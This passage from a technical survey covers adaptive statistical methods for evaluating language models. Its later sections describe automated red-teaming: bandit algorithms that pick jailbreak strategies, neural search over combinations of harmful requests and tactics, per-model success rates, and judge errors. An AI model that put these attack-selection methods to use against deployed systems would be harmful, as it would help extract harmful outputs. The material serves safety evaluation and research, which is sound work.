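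The paper's results only partly support its claim that the method halves the number of calls. With 50,000 calls, the method matched or beat uniform allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. When GPT-4.1 nano scored helpfulness, the method's largest error was 0.265, compared with 0.291 for uniform allocation with twice the calls. When the same model scored complexity, the method did worse, at 0.368 compared with 0.320. At an equal budget, the method beat uniform allocation in all eight combinations.

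The warm-up took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer, so a team limited to five calls per answer would run out before finishing it. Its length depends on a parameter that Saha and colleagues tuned, and a poor setting removed nearly all the gain at 50,000 calls. Repeated calls reduce only the judge's random variation, so a judge that consistently overrates long answers will still overrate them by the same amount on average after a hundred calls.

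### Failures too rare to estimate directly

If a prompt produces an unsafe output once in a million attempts, an evaluation budget won't cover enough trials to estimate its failure rate usefully. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the number of attempts until the first unsafe output. If the attempts are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, the average number is $1/p$, so it can be calculated from the failure rate and vice versa. The number of attempts is still meaningful when attempts depend on each other, as when an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal.

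An evaluator who stops after 100 safe outputs knows only that the first unsafe one would have taken more than 100 attempts. Medical researchers call such observations censored, as when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Davidov and colleagues use statistical methods from medical research to estimate a lower bound on the number of attempts needed to get an unsafe output from each new prompt, such as "at least 40 attempts". The bounds should hold for 90% of prompts. The researchers predict them with a trained model, then sample outputs for a separate set of prompts to determine how far to adjust them.

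That sampling uses the budget. Suppose it takes $f_i$ attempts to check the bound for prompt $i$. Stopping earlier can leave the check unfinished, and going further adds nothing, so the method allows either all $f_i$ attempts, with probability $\pi_i$, or none. Each checked prompt counts $1/\pi_i$ times, to represent similar prompts that were skipped. Large weights make the result unstable, so the method minimizes the average of $1/\pi_i$ while keeping the expected number of attempts it allows within the budget $B$, i.e. $\sum_i f_i\pi_i \le B$. The solution makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{f_i}$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt that needs 100 times as many attempts is a tenth as likely to be checked, but on average still gets ten times as much of the budget.

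Unlike a bandit algorithm, which adapts its sampling to the outputs, this method requires the evaluator to set every limit before sampling begins, because extending a run after a suspicious output would invalidate the guarantee.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 30 million completions by Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, of sentences from a set of about 99,000, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested, while an allocation that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The 90% applies to the whole population of prompts, so an evaluator cannot assume that 90% of the highest bounds also hold.

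*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends the approach to tasks that arrive one at a time, and also builds on Feldman and Romano's work on budgets for multi-turn jailbreaks. The method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, then adjusts the bounds and the probability of running a task as results come in. Unused budget carries over to later tasks. In tests on software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, the method gave tighter bounds than a simpler calibrated method and came closer to the 90% target. It could also predict the number of steps before an agent breaks a rule.

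### Why ordinary averages become biased

When earlier results decide where to sample next, the plain average of the results can be wrong even if every trial is fair. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and an evaluator looking for failures runs it once, then runs it again only if the first trial fails.

| Outcome | Probability | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, then stop | 0.50 | 0 |
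| Failure, then pass | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and a search for failures runs it a second time only if the first trial fails. The observed failure rate then averages $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.375$, well below the true 0.5. After a first failure, the second trial tends to pull the estimate back towards the true rate, but a first pass is never corrected because the search stops there. A search for failures therefore tends to make individual scenarios look safer than they are.

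Pooling all the trials produces the opposite error. In the airline replay with 50 trials, about 88% of the full policy's trials were failures, compared with 43% of all the recorded trials. The search succeeded in finding failures, but publishing 88% as the agent's failure rate would be a serious mistake.

Bayesian estimates are less exposed to this problem. The choice of the next prompt depends only on results already recorded, so it adds no evidence about any failure rate. Kher and colleagues can therefore update their Beta distributions as they would with a fixed number of trials. However, the estimates are right on average across scenarios only if the true failure rates follow the prior distribution. In the example above, the mean of the Beta distribution under a flat prior averages 0.48 over many repetitions, which is much closer to 0.5 but still low.

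### Correcting the estimates

The simplest correction is the separate uniform budget that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend. The evaluator fixes its size in advance and computes the published failure rate only from the trials in this budget. The search algorithm may also learn from these trials, provided it does not influence which scenarios they cover. The drawback is that the estimate ignores every trial the search chose.

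Inverse weighting uses those trials too. The evaluator records the probability $q_t(i)$ with which the algorithm chose scenario $i$ at trial $t$. With $N$ scenarios, a failure then counts as $1/(N q_t(i))$ and a pass as zero. For example, an algorithm chooses between a scenario that fails 90% of the time and one that fails 10% of the time, and picks the first with probability 0.9. The true average is 0.5, but the raw failure rate would be $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. With weighting, a failure on the first scenario counts as 0.56 and a failure on the second as 5, and the expected result is

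$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.56 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 5 \approx 0.5.$$

The probabilities may change after every trial without introducing bias, as long as the algorithm sets them before it sees the next outcome.

With a weight of 5, one rare event can move the estimate a long way. A purely greedy algorithm causes a worse problem, because it gives every scenario except the one it ranks highest a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for a scenario that had no chance of selection. Mixing in some uniform sampling, as *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) does in its experiments, gives every scenario a chance. If a fifth of the choices are uniform, no failure gets a weight above 5, however many scenarios there are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) warns that sampling guided by poor uncertainty estimates can be less accurate than uniform sampling.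 It adjusts the mixture to the quality of those estimates so that the result is never worse than uniform.

The evaluator must also decide when to stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. If an evaluator checks such an interval five times, at equally spaced sample sizes, there is about a 14% chance that it will miss the true value at least once. Anytime-valid intervals are wider, but they hold at every sample size simultaneously. Statisticians can construct them from e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid however often someone checks them. These intervals also deal with the lucky pass in the example, because they remain valid at whatever number of trials the algorithm stops.

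### When a fixed sampling rate does as well

The case for adaptive sampling is weaker when the aim is to estimate a simple average. Suppose an automatic judge scores every transcript and people check a few. Prediction-powered estimation averages the automatic scores and uses the human verdicts to correct for the judge's errors, weighting each verdict by the inverse of the probability that its transcript was chosen for checking. Sending people the transcripts on which the judge is least certain seems natural. An earlier scheme by Zrnic and Candès does this half the time and samples at a constant rate otherwise.

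*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) varied that mixture. Ignoring uncertainty altogether gave confidence intervals about as narrow as the half-and-half mixture did, and often slightly narrower, on one synthetic dataset and three real ones (text politeness, wine ratings and a post-election survey). Both approaches beat a baseline that sampled at a constant rate but never retrained its predictor, which suggests that most of the benefit came from retraining.

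Sfyraki and Wang's theory explains only part of this. They prove that if the evaluator must set the checking rate before looking at the current item, the best policy approaches a constant rate, the highest the budget allows. Past uncertainty then doesn't help set the rate. The proof does not cover rules that look at the current item first. Such rules can in principle do better if they predict the errors well, but they had no clear advantage in the experiments.

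The possible gain when estimating an average failure rate is often modest. For the four scenarios with failure rates of 0, 10, 50 and 90%, an evaluator who knew those rates in advance could match the precision of uniform allocation with about 30% fewer trials. Errors in guessing the rates would reduce that saving somewhat. Counting reliable prompts could save more trials, because the evaluator can stop repeating a prompt as soon as its results are clearly above or below the threshold.

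## Choosing the best model with fewer evaluations

A team deciding which model to deploy can stop testing a clearly poor candidate early, because its exact score won't affect the decision. The candidates may be models or *configurations* (combinations of a model, a prompt and settings such as temperature). A trial is one run of one candidate on one question.

Since only the final choice counts, the usual measure of success is *simple regret*, the true score of the best model minus the true score of the one the evaluator recommends. If four models answer 80, 75, 65 and 50% of questions correctly, recommending the second gives a simple regret of 5 percentage points. In the *fixed-budget* form of best-arm identification, the evaluator sets the number of trials in advance and tries to minimise the probability of recommending the wrong model.

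The difficulty of finding the best model depends mostly on how close its nearest competitors are. A common measure is $H_1=\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best model and model $i$, and the sum leaves out the best model. In the example, the gaps of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 contribute 400, 44 and 11, so separating the top two models accounts for nearly nine tenths of the difficulty.

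### Rejecting one model at a time

*Successive rejects* is a simple fixed-budget algorithm from 2010. It tests all the remaining models equally, drops the one with the lowest average, and repeats until one is left. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, describe its original schedule, in which each surviving model's running total of trials is proportional to $1/s$ when $s$ models remain. With four models and 380 trials, the schedule is:

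| Phase | Models left | New trials per model | Running total per model | Trials used in phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 120 | 80 |

If the results reflect the true order, the algorithm eliminates the 50% model after the first phase and the 65% model after the second. The top two then finish with 120 trials each, compared with 95 under uniform allocation. If each model answers a separate random set of questions, the final comparison still puts the top two in the wrong order about 18% of the time, only slightly below the 20% under uniform allocation. The advantage grows with the number of candidates. With 100 models, each finalist would get about eleven times as many trials as under uniform allocation.

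Khair and Komiyama kept the algorithm and changed only the schedule. Their schedule rejects weak models sooner, after 33 and 55 trials in this example, which leaves 145 for each finalist and lowers the 18% to about 15%. For normally distributed scores with equal variance, they prove that its worst-case error, adjusted for $H_1$, shrinks at no less than 11/12 of the best rate any adaptive algorithm could achieve. With the original schedule, that fraction falls towards a quarter as the number of models grows. The new schedule often did better in their experiments, but in one setting its early rejections hurt its performance. No fixed-budget algorithm is best on every problem, and *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (2023) proves that uniform allocation beats the original successive rejects in some cases.

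### Giving every model the same questions

The 18% assumed that the two finalists answered different questions, so one of them could lose by drawing harder ones. Giving both the same questions removes much of that luck. If models A and B each answer $n$ questions, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n},$$

where the covariance is zero if they answer separate random questions. For the 80% and 75% models, the first two terms are 0.16 and 0.1875. Now suppose that both models answer 70% of the questions correctly, only A answers another 10%, and only B another 5%. The covariance is $0.70-0.80\times0.75=0.10$, so sharing the questions cuts the numerator from 0.3475 to 0.1475.

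When both models answer the same 120 questions, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls from about 18% to 8%. With separate questions, each model would need about 283 for the same precision. In this example, sharing questions matters more than the choice of algorithm, since even uniform allocation with shared questions puts the top two in the wrong order only about 10% of the time.

Models can share questions even when they receive different numbers of trials. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a simple model of question difficulty, the variance of the estimated difference between two models' scores is lowest when the smaller set of questions lies entirely within the larger one. An evaluator can ensure this by running every model through the same list of questions in the same order.

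Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs) adds this pairing to successive rejects and has no settings to tune. In *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee that improves as the models' answers become more alike. Across 15 standard benchmarks, the method had a lower average error rate than every baseline. They report that it can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

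### Choosing again after every result

Successive rejects fixes its schedule before testing starts. UCB-E instead chooses again after each result, picking the model with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{a}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's average score so far, $n_i$ its number of trials and $a$ a setting that controls exploration. Unlike the UCB1 bonus, this one does not grow while a model waits.

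Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) applied UCB-E to language models in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, drawing a new question at random for each trial. The theory sets $a$ in proportion to the budget divided by $H_1$, but the evaluator doesn't know $H_1$, so they used $a=1$. With $m$ models and $T$ trials, the theory bounds the probability of a wrong choice by $2Tm\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{T-m}{18H_1}\big)$. This bound exceeds 1 for all six of their datasets, even if $T$ covers every question for every model, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

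Those experiments replayed stored scores for 103 to 205 models, prompts or configurations. The questions came from AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Zhou and colleagues report that their methods found a top performer with 5 to 15% of the full set of trials. On AlpacaEval, after they removed the model that also served as the judge, their methods needed 8% of the trials, while the baselines needed 80 to 90%. On the hardest dataset, choosing correctly in every run took more than 20%.

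These savings come from a comparison that counted any candidate close enough to the best as a correct choice and included no baseline that concentrated trials on the leading candidates. They are good evidence for using earlier results to allocate trials, but they don't show that UCB-E is better than successive rejects.

### Predicting missing scores

Models that succeed on one question often succeed on similar ones, so an evaluator can predict some results without running the trials. Zhou and colleagues' second method, UCB-E-LRF, makes these predictions with low-rank factorization. In its simplest form, which worked best, the predicted score is one number for the model multiplied by another for the question. The method fits 64 versions of this prediction, each with some results left out. It measures uncertainty by how much the versions disagree, and tests the chosen model on the question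 where they disagree most.

On the harder datasets, the predictions saved about another 10% of the full set of trials compared with UCB-E. On the easier ones, plain UCB-E needed 2 to 3% less.

Predictions can also be systematically wrong. Suppose a model has answered 40 of 100 questions, 30 of them correctly, and the factorization gives it a 0.9 chance of answering each of the other 60 correctly. It would actually get 42 of those right, so its true score is 72%. Treating the predictions as real results gives $(30+54)/100$, or 84%.

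*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects this error with a method called PULSE. PULSE tests the model on one of the remaining questions, chosen at random, and multiplies the prediction's error on that question by 60, because the question represents all 60. A pass adds 6 correct answers to the predicted total, for an estimate of 90%. A failure subtracts 54, for an estimate of 30%. The estimates average to the correct value of 72%, since $0.7\times90+0.3\times30=72$.

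One such estimate is very noisy, so PULSE averages many of them. It also gives the predictions less weight when they have been poor. Predictions reduce the noise only if they separate the questions a model will pass from those it will fail, which the identical predictions in this example cannot do. With the best weighting, predictions that correlate at 0.6 with the true scores would cut the variance by at least 36%.

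Tolochinsky and colleagues compared PULSE with UCB-E, which uses no predictions, and with a version that treated predictions as real scores. They tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 exam-style questions, and on a second set of 9,500 questions from five other benchmarks. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer trials than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. Treating predictions as real scores gave the worst results throughout.

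Tolochinsky and colleagues did not test UCB-E-LRF, so this does not contradict its gains. Zhou and colleagues found that using the predicted scores without the uncertainty estimates lost much of the benefit on a hard dataset. Both results suggest that an evaluator should use predictions only with some check on their errors. PULSE also had the advantage of learning about the questions from older models' recorded answers, which may not be available for a new benchmark.

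### Unequal costs and when to stop

The methods so far measure the budget in trials, but a trial of one model can cost many times as much as a trial of another. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) accounts for this with the *Gittins index*. A model's index is the score at which the evaluator would be indifferent between accepting a guaranteed alternative with that score and continuing to test the model.

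For example, suppose one model has finished the benchmark with a score of 0.75. Another has an estimated score of 0.70 and one batch of questions left, which will move the estimate to either 0.60 or 0.80 with equal probability. If the batch costs $c$, converted to the same scale as the scores, the index $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha=-c+\tfrac12(0.80)+\tfrac12\alpha,$$

which gives $\alpha=0.80-2c$. At a cost of 0.01, the index is 0.78, which beats 0.75, so the evaluator should run the batch. At a cost of 0.04, it is 0.72, so the evaluator should stop and choose the finished model. The general rule tests the unfinished model with the highest index and stops when a finished model has the highest.

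This policy is optimal if the models' results are independent, the estimates behave as if normally distributed, and the evaluator may recommend only a model that has completed the benchmark. In practice, Xie and colleagues relax the last condition and recommend, at any point, the model whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest. The optimality proof doesn't cover this choice.

They tested the method on GSM8K, PIQA, AlpacaEval and the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older exam benchmark, with 1,500 configurations per subject. It often reached nearly zero simple regret with 1 to 2% of the budget needed to test everything, and its stopping rule typically triggered at 1 to 10%. Its advantage over UCB-E, UCB-E-LRF and SySRs was clearest on MMLU. Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose promising configurations, sometimes had lower regret on subjects with few questions.

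The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Xie and colleagues chose the setting that balances cost against quality on the same benchmarks. The stronger of their two versions also took its starting assumptions about typical scores from the data it was tested on. A team with a new benchmark would need another way to choose both the setting and the assumptions.

Other methods extend cost-aware selection to different kinds of results. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses head-to-head comparisons and assumes that one model beats all the others. In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider several objectives, such as accuracy and speed, and look for all configurations that no other configuration beats on every objective.

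### Ranking translation systems with human judges

Efficient allocation matters more when people do the scoring, because they are slower and more expensive than automatic judges. Zouhar and colleagues studied WMT, an annual machine-translation competition in which people score the systems' translations. They replayed 290,000 human scores from 37 contests between 2023 and 2025, with an average of 15 systems each. They aimed to rank all the systems, giving the most weight to mistakes near the top.

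One simple proposal is to choose each system with probability proportional to the inverse of its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the trials and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. No system drops out, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the budget in advance.

If system $m$ has importance $\omega_m$ and receives $n_m$ trials, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted sum of the variances of the systems' mean scores is $\sum_m\omega_m\sigma^2/n_m$. For a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when $n_m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\omega_m}$. Zouhar and colleagues set the importance to $1/\text{rank}^2$, so the best allocation is proportional to $1/\text{rank}$.

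This optimality result requires independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. In the WMT data, the variances are slightly unequal because the better systems' scores vary less, and the errors are correlated because the systems share the same texts. The calculation also ignores the gaps between systems, so a leader that is far ahead still gets the most trials. Even under these error conditions, the rule approaches the best allocation only as the current ranking approaches the true one.

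The table gives the average agreement with the ranking from all the human scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Mistakes near the top count most | All mistakes count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Inverse rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| UCB | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.922 | 0.880 |

Inverse-rank sampling did best on the top-ranked models, narrowly ahead of successive rejects. Both did worse than uniform allocation when all mistakes counted equally. Thompson sampling had no advantage by either measure.

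Zouhar and colleagues state that UCB, unlike their sampling rules, is not guaranteed to recover the full ranking even with unlimited trials. Their proof covers rules that always give every system at least some fixed probability of selection. It excludes UCB but does not show that UCB fails. In their version of UCB, a system's bonus grows while it goes unselected, so with unlimited texts UCB would keep selecting every system, although more and more rarely. In the replay, UCB produced the best full ranking of the five methods in the table.

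The order of the texts also matters. When the easiest came first, the top-weighted agreement for inverse-rank sampling fell from 0.951 to 0.849, below uniform allocation's 0.873. Inverse-rank sampling had tested the leading systems on more of the list, so harder texts lowered their averages. Estimating each text's difficulty and correcting for it raised the agreement to 0.903.

The basic analysis also assumes that annotators' standards do not drift. Zouhar and colleagues warn that adaptive allocation could itself make annotators stricter, because they see more good translations as the evaluation goes on. The leading systems would then receive a larger share of their scores under the stricter standard than the weaker systems would. Replaying stored scores can't reveal this effect, and Zouhar and colleagues leave the problem to better annotation rules. WMT adopted this kind of adaptive allocation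 for its live human evaluation in 2026.

### What happens to rejected models

All of these methods measure weak models less precisely. In the four-model example, the first model eliminated has only 60 trials, so a 95% interval around a score of 50% extends about 13 points each way. Under Khair and Komiyama's schedule, it would have 33 trials and an interval of about 17 points each way. Either sample may be enough to reject the model, but not to publish its score or to measure how much its next version improves. The winner's score is more precise but tends to be too high because the evaluator picked the highest of several noisy averages. Adaptive sampling can add its own bias.

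Rejecting a model also relies on the assumption that it will not change. If a developer fixes the 50% model after the first phase so that it can answer 90% of the questions, successive rejects will never test it again. UCB-E and the Gittins policy do not formally reject models, but they update a model's score or index only when they test it, so they may never return to it if another model stays ahead. Inverse-rank sampling would still give the last of 15 systems about 2% of the trials, but the old results would dominate its average.

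## Choosing attack strategies in a red-team campaign

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team testing a language model usually has several strategies for getting it to do something it should refuse, and a limited number of conversations to try them in. A bandit algorithm treats each strategy as an arm and each conversation as a trial, with a reward of 1 if the judge rules that the attack succeeded. Adapting to the target can help because models have different weaknesses. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) cites one attack that succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

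### Four allocation rules on three models

RedTWIZ competed in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams attacked coding assistants built by five others. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 scored conversations with every defender. From the second tournament onwards, each pair also held 200 unscored conversations beforehand so that attackers could probe for weaknesses.

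Horal and colleagues simulated this format to decide how to allocate the scored conversations. They used three models, all now superseded. In each simulation, they spread 200 probing conversations evenly over seven strategies, then ran 200 more under one of four rules. The table gives the success rate in the second 200.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
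| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Adaptive allocation helped most on Claude, the most resistant model, because one strategy succeeded more than 70% of the time and most others did much worse. On Llama, every strategy succeeded at least 55% of the time under round-robin, so choosing well gained little. Epsilon-greedy lagged on Claude because it picked at random 30% of the time. If the best strategy succeeds 72% of the time and a random one 29%, the expected rate is $0.7\times0.72+0.3\times0.29$, or about 59%, close to the observed 57%. Thompson sampling led UCB on Claude by ten conversations in a single run, which could easily be chance.

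The adaptive rules' scores overstate their performance because they exclude the probing phase, which gave the rules about 28 results per strategy before scoring began. Over all 400 conversations, Thompson sampling's success rate on Claude would be about 50%, assuming that the probing conversations succeeded as often as round-robin did.

The team chose UCB for the tournaments, even though Thompson sampling scored highest on Claude, because they wanted to keep using a range of strategies. On Llama, Thompson sampling gave 121 of its 200 conversations to one strategy and none to two others. UCB used all seven strategies, gave at most 57 conversations to any of them, and had the same overall success rate. One of the two strategies that Thompson sampling never used had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under round-robin, a slightly better rate than that of the strategy it used most. The unused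 strategy had probably done badly by chance in the probing phase.

UCB doesn't guarantee this variety, though. On Claude, where the strategies differed more, it gave 136 conversations to one strategy and none to three others. Thompson sampling favoured the same strategy even more, giving it 198 conversations.

UCB can also spread its trials too thinly. Within most strategies, the team had to choose among ten categories of harmful goal. UCB gave each category between 8.7 and 11.6% of the conversations, almost the same as round-robin, because with so few results per category, the uncertainty bonus outweighed the differences in success. Horal and colleagues used epsilon-greedy for this second choice because it had the highest success rate, 87.5% compared with 85% for UCB, though that difference could be due to chance.

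### Searching a space too large to try

Seven strategies are few enough to try each one many times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with far more options. It combines a harmful request with one or more tactics from a public collection and gives the combination to an attacking model as its instructions. With 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, there are about 670 million combinations with one tactic and more than 8 trillion with two. No budget covers even one trial of each, so the algorithm has to learn about each combination from similar ones.

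It does this with neural Thompson sampling. Zymet and colleagues represent each text by ten numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In each trial, the algorithm draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts a reward $\mu$ for each. The algorithm then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance

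$$\sigma^2=\lambda\,g^{\top}U^{-1}g,$$

and runs the combination with the highest score. Here $g$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to each of the network's weights, and $U$ accumulates the same information from past trials. A combination unlike anything tried before gets a large variance and therefore a better chance of a high draw. After the judge's verdict, the algorithm retrains the network. It also blocks any combination that has already succeeded.

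The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the algorithm explores. The table compares random choice with two values of $\lambda$, using 10,000 trials each against Llama 3 70B.

| | Random choice | More exploration | Less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

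With less exploration, the algorithm found five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 22% more requests. With more exploration, it found about a third as many successes but covered more requests, and the attacks were hardly more alike than those chosen at random. The other two target models showed the same pattern. The better setting therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants many examples of a weakness or a wide range of them.

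Some of this learning carries over to another model. A low-exploration network trained on Mistral 7B succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3 without retraining, compared with 9% for random choice and 45% for a network trained on Llama 3. A network trained on Llama 3 did almost as well on Mistral 7B as one trained on Mistral 7B.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, put more of the work into the attackers. They trained ten versions of an attacking model, each in a different style, and used a bandit algorithm to choose among them according to how the target responded. To measure how evenly the choices were spread, they used normalised entropy,

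$$H=-\frac{\sum_i s_i\ln s_i}{\ln 10},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of attempts that went to style $i$. A value of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means that every attempt used the same style.

On Llama 3.1 8B, replacing uniform choice with epsilon-greedy raised the success rate of single attempts from 55.8 to 58.7%, or three more successes on the 104 test requests, while the entropy fell from 0.98 to 0.67. When the attackers had no specialised training, the bandit algorithm raised the success rate more, from 38.5 to 50.9%. Most of the full system's advantage over the untrained baseline thus came from training the attackers.

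Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can also help diagnose a model's weaknesses. In their GPT-4o results, however, epsilon-greedy gave 46% of its attempts to a style that received only 7% under UCB. A rule that exploits early successes can settle on a style because of a few lucky results, so an evaluator should look at each style's success rate and number of trials, not its share of the attempts.

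### Repeated and false successes

Like the airline policy, all of these rules give full credit for finding the same weakness again. Once a planner has found a strategy that works 70% of the time, it has no incentive to look for a different weakness that it could exploit 20% of the time.

A similar narrowing can happen inside a single attacker. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model by rewarding only success, while training the defending model to resist it. By the end of three training runs, the attacks written for the same goal were 61 to 63% as varied as at the start, or 68 to 72% after correcting for their greater length. The success rate of first attempts against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58 and 85%. Tava did not test any other reward, so the experiment cannot show how much of the narrowing the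 reward caused.

The Amazon competition tried to discourage repetition by multiplying each team's success rate by a diversity score. The penalty was mild. In the first tournament, it reduced the winning team's success rate against one defender from 33.5% to 31.6%. The score measured overlap in wording, so a team could score well by exploiting one weakness in many different words. Sahai and colleagues note that the score encourages attackers to paraphrase attacks that have worked.

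A lenient judge causes a separate problem, because the planner also learns from false successes. Suppose a strategy truly succeeds with probability $s$, and the judge recognises a fraction $r$ of real successes but also accepts a fraction $f$ of failed attacks. The planner then sees a success rate of

$$rs+f(1-s)=f+(r-f)s,$$

so the judge shrinks the gap between any two strategies by a factor of $r-f$. Horal and colleagues tested one judge that recognised 99% of the conversations containing malicious code. Its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged nearly nine in ten of the harmless ones. Under that judge, a true gap of 40 percentage points between two strategies would look like a gap of about 5. The judge they chose instead recognised only 75% of malicious code but wrongly flagged about one harmless conversation in seven, which would leave a gap of about 24 points. For choosing strategies,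 missing some successes did much less damage than accepting so many failures.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors for every strategy. If one strategy tends to produce replies that look harmful but are not, the judge can rank it above a better one, and more trials will only reinforce the wrong ranking. The simulations used the team's own judges both to guide the planners and to measure their success, so the results would not reveal this error.

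*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapted a search algorithm called Go-Explore to red-teaming and tested bonus rewards meant to guide it. With the bonuses alone, the search returned 18 findings, none of which was a verified attack.

### Rewarding new kinds of failure

One remedy is to give credit only for failures that are real and new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a red-teaming system partly by the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time. It also measures how many of six threat categories the system covers, and experts check a sample of the findings for false positives. These measures evaluate a finished campaign, but an algorithm can also credit only real, new failures when choosing the next attempt.

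*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) introduced a bandit algorithm called Good-UCB. Its motivating example was power grids, where engineers may have only minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. Finding the same fault twice is useless. The equivalent in red-teaming is to give a reward of 1 the first time any strategy exposes a particular weakness, and 0 after that.

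The value of a strategy is then the probability that its next attempt will expose a weakness nobody has found yet. The algorithm estimates this probability by counting the weaknesses that have appeared exactly once and dividing by the number of attempts. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimator during wartime work on German ciphers. To see why it works, suppose an attempt exposes weakness $x$ with probability $P(x)$. After $n$ attempts, the expected probability of finding something new is $\sum_x P(x)(1-P(x))^n$, while the expected value of the estimate is $\sum_x P(x)(1-P(x))^{n-1}$. The two differ by at most $1/n$.

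Good-UCB adds an uncertainty bonus and picks the strategy with the highest value of

$$\frac{u_i}{n_i}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}},$$

where $u_i$ is the number of weaknesses that strategy $i$ has exposed once and that no other strategy has exposed, and $C$ controls exploration. Suppose strategy A has succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts, but only by exposing the same two weaknesses 15 times each. Strategy B has succeeded in 6 of 40, exposing four weaknesses once and a fifth twice. Ordinary UCB compares success rates of 0.75 and 0.15 and picks A. Good-UCB compares estimates of 0 and 0.10 and picks B.

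Good-UCB's possible advantage over uniform allocation depends on how unevenly the undiscovered items are distributed across arms. Bubeck and colleagues simulated seven arms on which the share of interesting items halved from one arm to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. Their formulas imply that, with very many items, Good-UCB needs half as many trials as uniform allocation to reduce the undiscovered share on every arm to 0.8%. This assumes that the arms have no items in common and that every item on an arm is equally likely to appear. Attack strategies often expose the same weakness, which violates the first assumption, but Good-UCB also beat uniform allocation in a simulation where neither assumption held. Its general guarantee does not help at small budgets, because with seven strategies and 200 attempts it allows a shortfall of more than 1,400 discoveries.

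It is harder in practice to decide when two successful conversations expose the same weakness. If the evaluator labels every success as a new weakness, $u_i/n_i$ is just the success rate, and Good-UCB goes back to repeating whatever works. If the labels are too broad, the algorithm may underuse a strategy that could still expose distinct weaknesses. False successes are especially harmful because a judge's scattered errors can look like many new weaknesses. An evaluator should therefore verify a finding before crediting it, and could then weight it by its impact, as the airline policy did.

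### The tournament record

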